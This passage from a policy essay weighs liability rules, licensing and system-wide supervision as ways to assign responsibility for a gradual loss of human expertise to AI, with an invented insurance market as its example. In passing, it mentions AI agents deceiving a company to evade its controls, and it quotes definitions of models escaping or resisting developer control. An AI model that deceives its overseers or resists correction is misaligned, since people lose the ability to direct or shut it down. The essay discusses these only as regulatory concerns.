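Under joint and several liability, a victim could collect the full amount from any frontier developer in a model's chain of development. This protects victims when one company is bankrupt or abroad. It can also improve conduct early, because a developer that might pay for another's mistakes has reason to check who builds on its model. But it would not link rivals that each supply their own customers, because they do not contribute to the same model. It also applies only to parties a court has found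 responsible, and in the market of 200 insurers the difficulty was finding anyone responsible at all.

### Dividing the bill by market share

American courts once had to decide who should pay for an injury that any of several companies could have caused. From the 1940s to 1971, many companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Years later, some of their daughters developed cancer. The companies had all used the same formula, and hardly any daughter could show which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a daughter to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of sales unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

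Suppose triage software injures patients in many hospitals, causing €100 million in losses, and nobody can establish which product each hospital used. If four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the market, they would pay €40 million, €30 million, €20 million and €10 million. The California court later held that each company owes only its own share, so if the smallest developer had gone bankrupt, the patients would not recover its €10 million.

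Under this rule, a developer that sold less would pay less, but one that made its product safer would share the savings with its rivals. If the largest developer prevented €10 million of injuries, its own bill would fall by only €4 million. This weak incentive would matter more for AI models, which differ, than it did for DES pills, which were identical. But courts would seldom need the rule for ordinary injuries, because they could usually identify the developer from a hosted model's logs.

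Today, a supplier with 40 per cent of the market would owe nothing for the insurance industry's lost expertise, because the law does not recognise that loss as an injury. *Sindell* does not solve this problem, since it helped claimants who had a recognised injury but could not identify who caused it. The four suppliers in the insurance market are already known.

A legislature could change that by letting a public body claim for the loss and splitting the cost among developers in proportion to their sales. If losing the industry's expertise did €20 billion of damage, as guessed earlier, the four developers would owe €8 billion, €6 billion, €4 billion and €2 billion, or about €118 million for each of the 170 automated firms. The largest could no longer escape liability by arguing that the harm would have happened without it. If it believed there was a 1 per cent chance of the loss, each customer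 would add about €1.2 million to its expected costs. It would then have reason to charge more or, if the law counted only firms without trained staff, to offer better terms to insurers that kept theirs.

Of the liability rules considered here, this one comes closest to changing a developer's conduct before a gradual loss of control, because it would work like a tax on dependence. The practical problems are large. Someone would have to decide when the expertise was lost and what it was worth. A developer that expected to be bankrupt or sold by then could ignore the charge. If insurers ran an open-weight model themselves, there would be no sales to count, so its share would go uncollected or fall on the companies that still had customers. Courts might also object, as they did when New York tried to charge fossil fuel producers for past emissions, although a charge announced in advance would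 be fairer.

### Sending every claim to one payer

Nuclear law avoids arguments about who caused what by sending, or "channelling", every claim to one party. Tran describes how international conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly and exclusively liable, so victims need not choose among defendants. Under the Paris Convention, compensation comes in layers, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state where the plant is, and €300 million from the member states together. Claims expire, generally after ten years for property and, under later protocols, thirty for personal injury.

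*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for developers of frontier models, who would be strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences" up to a cap. The cap is meant to keep the risk insurable, and the paper points out that a company's solvency limits what it can pay anyway.

Weil opposes this bargain for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so a government can cap liability and rely on safety rules instead. No comparable rules exist for very capable AI, and a cap would relieve developers of the extreme risks that he most wants them to bear. His objection seems sound if the purpose is to change what developers do, though a cap looks better for making sure that victims are paid.

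The nuclear precedent also puts liability on the plant's operator, who can shut the plant down, and normally protects the company that built the reactor, whereas the AI proposals put liability on the developer. Applied to AI, the nuclear rule would make the hospital or the insurer pay, since the deployer decides what to hand over. Tran doubts that small companies using AI could absorb such losses, and thinks choosing the right party in such a fragmented industry is close to infeasible. But sending all claims to the developer has a drawback too, because an insurer that owed nothing would have even less reason to keep trained staff.

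Channelling liability requires a triggering event, whoever pays. Tran expects disputes over what would count as an "AI incident". When an industry gradually loses the skills to do its work, there is no such event, so a channelling rule would determine in advance who is liable, but that party would never have to pay.

Compulsory insurance has the same weakness. Insurers charge for claims they may have to pay, so if nobody can claim for a gradual loss of control, they would charge nothing for that risk. A cautious insurer would then approve a system that makes few mistakes and leads thousands of firms to dismiss their experts. Tran adds that private insurance works best when harms are bounded and foreseeable, and worst when they are complex and slow. Lloyd's insurers already cover some AI failures, but these are losses that a business can identify and add up.

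### Funds that pay before the harm

Industry-funded compensation can work without a culprit or a court case. Since 1988 the United States has paid people injured by common vaccines from a fund financed by a 75-cent tax on each dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. For COVID vaccines, international bodies ran schemes that paid injured people in poorer countries without proof of fault. Tran sees such funds as a possible remedy for diffuse or delayed AI harms that nobody can attribute, but warns that they may be short of money or that the public may subsidise private profits.

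The COVID schemes also protected manufacturers from costly lawsuits so that they could distribute vaccines quickly, which made sense in a pandemic. An AI fund of the same design could speed up adoption, because developers would pay a predictable levy and face less legal risk. It would establish who pays for harm, but it might also increase dependence on AI.

A fund could instead spend its money on prevention. In the insurance example, the industry would avoid the loss if 61 insurers kept staff who can settle claims without AI, which would cost each insurer €1 million a year. A levy on the four developers in proportion to their sales would pay for these staff. The developers would owe €24.4 million, €18.3 million, €12.2 million and €6.1 million a year, or about €360,000 per customer. No insurer would have to act against its own interests to protect the industry, and it would not matter which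 developer's customers had pushed the industry past the threshold.

An arrangement like this is hardly liability any more, because nobody has to be at fault and nobody has yet been hurt. A public body with powers that courts do not have would need to decide how many trained people the industry needs, collect the levy from every supplier, including foreign ones, and check that the insurers kept their staff.

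## Could licensing developers give the threat an owner?

A licensing authority decides whether an activity may begin, and the applicant has to convince it. It can therefore act before anyone is hurt, whereas a court decides afterwards who must pay. The authority can also attach conditions, carry out inspections and withdraw its permission, and if things go badly, the public can ask why it agreed. An ownerless threat lacks a body that is both answerable and able to act, and licensing provides one.

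But the licensing authority owns only the part of the threat that it is allowed to consider when it decides on a licence. Every antibiotic needs a licence, yet resistance still has no owner because licensing does not limit the total amount people take. Licences for AI models could also fail to limit total use.

### From licences to disclosure

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for a licensing agency at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. He suggested that it license AI work above a certain scale of capability, with the power to revoke licences, and that independent experts audit the models. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM urged senators to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Her proposal got less attention, but a gradual loss of control would come from how AI is used.

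Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted a process for setting safety standards, a registration and reporting system so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement. Enforcement could come from a supervisor with the power to impose penalties, or from requiring a licence to deploy or even develop a model. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities and would be excessive for the models of the time.

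California considered a strong regulator in 2024. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models and required outside audits from 2028. Companies that rent out large computer clusters would have had to be able to shut down a customer's training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. An Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 described a "light-touch approach" that set no particular standards for developers' safety plans.

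Altman had changed his mind by then. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that having to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

### The rules that exist

Governments in the United States and the EU now have several rules or agreements for the most capable models. None is a licence.

| Rule | Start | Main duty on developers |
|---|---|---|
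| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register, publish safety plans and report incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Undergo independent audits every year |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits |

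California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a model, and tell the state's emergency office about serious incidents within 15 days. None of these duties requires them to wait for the state's approval. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, and private individuals cannot sue over non-compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistle-blowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53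 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The audits in Illinois, which Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie mentions in an overview of American rules, should partly address that criticism there.

New York's law looks more like a licence, but it only requires registration. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the supervising office's costs. The law requires the statement to list the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and to be renewed at least every two years. None of this information would help the office judge whether a model is safe. Developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million, which is 0.6 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

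The version that New York lawmakers passed in June 2025 was stricter, because it barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes, which she signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law no longer includes the ban.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any authority in the table, since it can fine a provider and have its model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, but they do not have to ask for permission. The White House accord creates no legal duty.

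China comes closer to licensing. Since August 2023, companies there have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public, and in practice they wait for the internet regulator's clearance. The assessment mostly covers content, including political content. Companies that use AI only internally are exempt, so an insurer's claims software would normally need no clearance.

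### Must the harm come from a single incident?

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the Act, gives the definition of "catastrophic risk" in one long sentence. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage "arising from a single incident". In the incident, the model must do one of three things:

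- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Lawyers have laid out this sentence differently. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) applies the single-incident requirement to both deaths and damage. Mayer Brown (2025) lists deaths as (a) and damage as (b) and attaches the requirement only to (b), so one could argue that 60 deaths spread over a year would count.

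The rest of the sentence makes that unlikely. The list of three kinds of conduct comes right after the words about a single incident. If those words limited only property damage, the list would too, and any 51 deaths would count, however the model contributed to them. Lawmakers who listed weapons and murder can hardly have meant the list to apply only to property. Goodwin's reading is better, though a court could disagree.

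New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A triage system that contributed to ten deaths a month across hundreds of hospitals would therefore fall outside both laws. The Future of Life Institute's model liability bill, by contrast, would count those deaths together over 12 months. Removing the words "single incident" wouldn't bring the system under either law, because misjudging chest pain is not on the list of conduct.

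A gradual loss of control meets no part of the definition. It can happen without killing anyone or destroying property, and the software does what its users ask. SB 53 lists "loss of control" among the incidents developers must report, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. Both states also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a federal agency that ran its offices on AI would not count either.

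The attack on Hugging Face may not even qualify as a reportable incident. It injured nobody, and its cost seems to have been far below $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but lawyers could dispute whether the attack met that condition.

California's lawmakers wanted early notice of rare disasters, and a narrow definition of harm tells companies what to look for. But they made that definition harder to revise than the definition of who is covered. From 2027, a state department must recommend yearly updates to the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but has no such duty for "catastrophic risk". New York's office must report every year from 2028 and can recommend changes to any part of that state's law.

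### The wider European definition

The EU's AI Act has no such list of conduct and no single-incident rule. It defines systemic risk as a risk that significantly affects the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must be able to spread widely through products that companies build on the model.

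The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply. Those that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them or resists changes to its goals. In the invented insurance market, by contrast, every insurer could still switch off its software but couldn't settle claims afterwards.

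Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which the code defines more loosely. Its drafters said that a risk may be more likely to be systemic if it grows with the number of users, builds up over time or is hard to reverse, and gave threats to economic security and democratic processes as examples. That describes a gradual loss of control fairly well. A developer that followed the code conscientiously would at least have to ask whether its model contributed to one.

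However, the developer makes the first judgement about which other risks matter, and it would have to count its own commercial success among them. The Act also ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, but older, cheaper models may be good enough to settle small claims. Meta refused to sign the code, though it still has to comply with the Act.

### A power to block releases

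In September 2026, US senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block the release of AI models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters reported from unnamed sources. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and they could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text or settled who would test the models.

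Even this blocking power would not quite have been a licence. Under a licensing law, a model stays unreleased until the authority agrees, whereas under a blocking power it can be released unless the authority acts. The government would have had to find the danger and defend its finding in court, probably against a company that knew far more about the model.

The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The Democrats won those elections and will control both chambers from January. Cruz now hopes for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But Donald Trump, who has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, can veto any resulting bill.

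A published House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Crowell & Moring also describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. The Sanders-Casar bill is closer to Altman's 2023 proposal, but it has little chance of becoming law while Trump is president.

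The word "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act excludes slow harms almost by definition. In the invented market, a few firms could have prevented the loss of expertise while it was still years away. Once the loss was imminent, the power to suspend a model would have been much less useful.

The dispute over state laws also affects who owns the threat. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from making their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor has not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version is a safer way to give the threat an owner, because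 a federal AI law that overrode the states could leave the same gap as in the New York climate case if a later government declined to use it.

### One model at a time

If Congress did create a licensing agency, each of the four developers in the invented market could apply with claims software that makes few mistakes and resists attackers. The agency would have no reason to refuse any of them, and 170 firms would still give up human judgement. An agency that studied the four applications together might notice the problem, but it could not say which model to reject.

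Licences can limit a total, however. Many countries set a maximum catch of cod and divide it among licensed boats, and the court in the Raymond Basin did something similar with groundwater. An AI regulator could decide that at most 100 of the 200 insurers may rely on the software without keeping staff who can settle claims themselves. It could then divide the 100 places by market share:

| Developer | Customers now | Places without trained staff | Customers that must keep staff |
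|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 40 | 28 |
| B | 51 | 30 | 21 |
| C | 34 | 20 | 14 |
| D | 17 | 10 | 7 |

The other 70 customers could keep using the software as long as they kept their staff, which would cost them €70 million a year in total if each paid the €1 million assumed earlier. None could avoid the rule by switching developers, because every developer's places would be full. The industry would stay 10 firms below the 110 at which the harm begins.

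The regulator would not know the real threshold, so it would have to set a limit with very little evidence. The scheme also would not cover any insurer that ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

Requiring insurers to keep trained staff would be a simpler way around the open-weight problem. In most countries, insurers already need a licence to operate, as do banks, hospitals, doctors and airlines, so the licensing authority could add this condition. In this example, a condition on deployment would work better than a new licence for developers, and it would be closer to Montgomery's advice than to Altman's.

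Licensing developers would still help with dangers that belong to a particular model, such as an ability to help make weapons. An agency could also make each licence for a hosted model conditional on regular reports of which industries use it and how often they delegate complete tasks. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a model's intended uses but not its actual ones. In New York, developers must file a statement containing all the information the new office requires, so the office could perhaps ask for actual uses without another law, though a developer might argue that this went beyond the Act's purpose.

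### Watching the whole

Financial regulators faced this problem in the crisis of 2007–08. Until then, they had concentrated on whether each bank was sound, but many banks that looked sound held similar mortgage investments and got into trouble together. Governments responded by giving some authorities the job of watching the system as a whole. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) traces two international arrangements to that crisis, the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks.

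Under Basel III, a national authority can make banks hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, when lending across the economy grows too fast. It can do this even if each bank's own loans look safe, because the requirement depends on total lending. An insurance regulator could similarly require no spare staff while few firms had automated, then require more as the number grew. Firms that delegated early would lose little, and the regulator would not have to guess the exact threshold in advance.

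The EU already tracks how much financial firms depend on technology companies. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. European supervisors use the registers to find suppliers that too many firms depend on, and in November 2025 they designated 19 as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can examine these companies directly. They could also use the registers to find out how many insurers use AI for claims and whose models they use.

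The law mainly addresses disruption. An insurer must plan how it would leave a supplier that performs an important function, but a plan to move the work to another AI company would probably be enough. Such a plan would let the insurer keep settling claims if one developer failed, but it would not preserve the skill of settling them by hand.

Dependence also makes it harder for a government to shut a model down. If a government suspended developer A's software after the insurers' experienced staff had retired, 68 insurers might be unable to pay claims. The government would hesitate, as governments hesitate to let a large bank fail. After 2008, regulators required the biggest banks to write plans for their own orderly failure. Hospitals and insurers could similarly prepare for a shutdown by regularly working without AI for a week, which would reveal lost skills while some staff could still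 teach them.

New York has put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services. Because the department also supervises insurers and banks, it would be well placed to compare what developers report with what their customers do, at least in finance.

Other areas, such as newspapers and friendships, have no obvious supervisor like the bodies that license doctors, and few people would want a public authority to decide how much of a country's culture AI may produce. Governments also tend to supervise themselves less strictly than they supervise companies. A body that monitored AI's role across society would need a mandate to collect figures from regulators in many industries and publish warnings, while the regulators kept the power to act. It would be weaker than a licensing agency, but at least one institution would be answerable for noticing a gradual loss of control.

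Governments created the Financial Stability Board after an obvious crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving national AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to an AI crisis. A slow loss of skills may never cause a crisis, so a government would have to create such a body based on statistics alone.

### Capture, newcomers and escape abroad

Companies that need an agency's permission have strong reasons to influence it. Anthropic has pitched a draft bill in Washington, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relays a report by Politico. Under the bill, the government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a cyberattack, biological weapons or an escape from its developer's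 controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge first, and no other agency could act on its own. Auditors could take fees from the companies they audit.

There is a good argument for involving a judge, since a government could otherwise use the power to punish a company it disliked. But a developer that helps write the definition of harm is unlikely to include dependence on its own products. The choice of department also matters, because the Commerce Department exists to promote American business. Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and Congress split it up partly because the two jobs conflicted.

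Companies can also challenge a mandate after it exists. In 2010 Congress created a council that could place large non-bank companies under stricter financial supervision, and it designated four. The insurer MetLife persuaded a court to overturn its designation in 2016, and by the end of 2018 the council had released the other three.

Licensing also favours established companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over more customers. In 2023 some critics suspected that this was a motive for proposing it, although Altman had suggested sparing small companies. American laws now spare them by applying only above certain thresholds. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned that differing state rules weigh most heavily on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is stronger against broad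 AI laws than against laws with these thresholds.

Because of the exemptions, an insurer could switch from a supervised developer to a model that the rules do not cover. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about 17 times the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

Licensing every developer would raise a different worry. Suppose the cost drove C and D out of the invented market, and their 51 customers split between A and B in proportion to the existing shares. A would have 97 customers and B would have 73, so either could prevent the harm by withdrawing, provided that no more than 36 of A's customers, or 12 of B's, switched to the other. Having fewer developers would make it easier to give the threat an owner, but two companies would then decide how the whole industry works.

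A government can keep foreign developers out of its market more easily than it can license them. New York's Act covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a foreign company that serves New Yorkers has to register if it is large enough. A government can block a hosted service if the company refuses to comply, but not the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. International licensing looks unlikely. Wilkinson and colleagues think that the United States has no incentive to accept treaty limits on its industry, and that China cannot accept outside inspection of confidential weights and training.

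A country could limit its own dependence without either government's agreement, because it already licenses its hospitals, banks and insurers. Its firms would pay for spare staff that foreign competitors did not employ. This extra cost would matter little to a hospital but more to an insurer that sells abroad.
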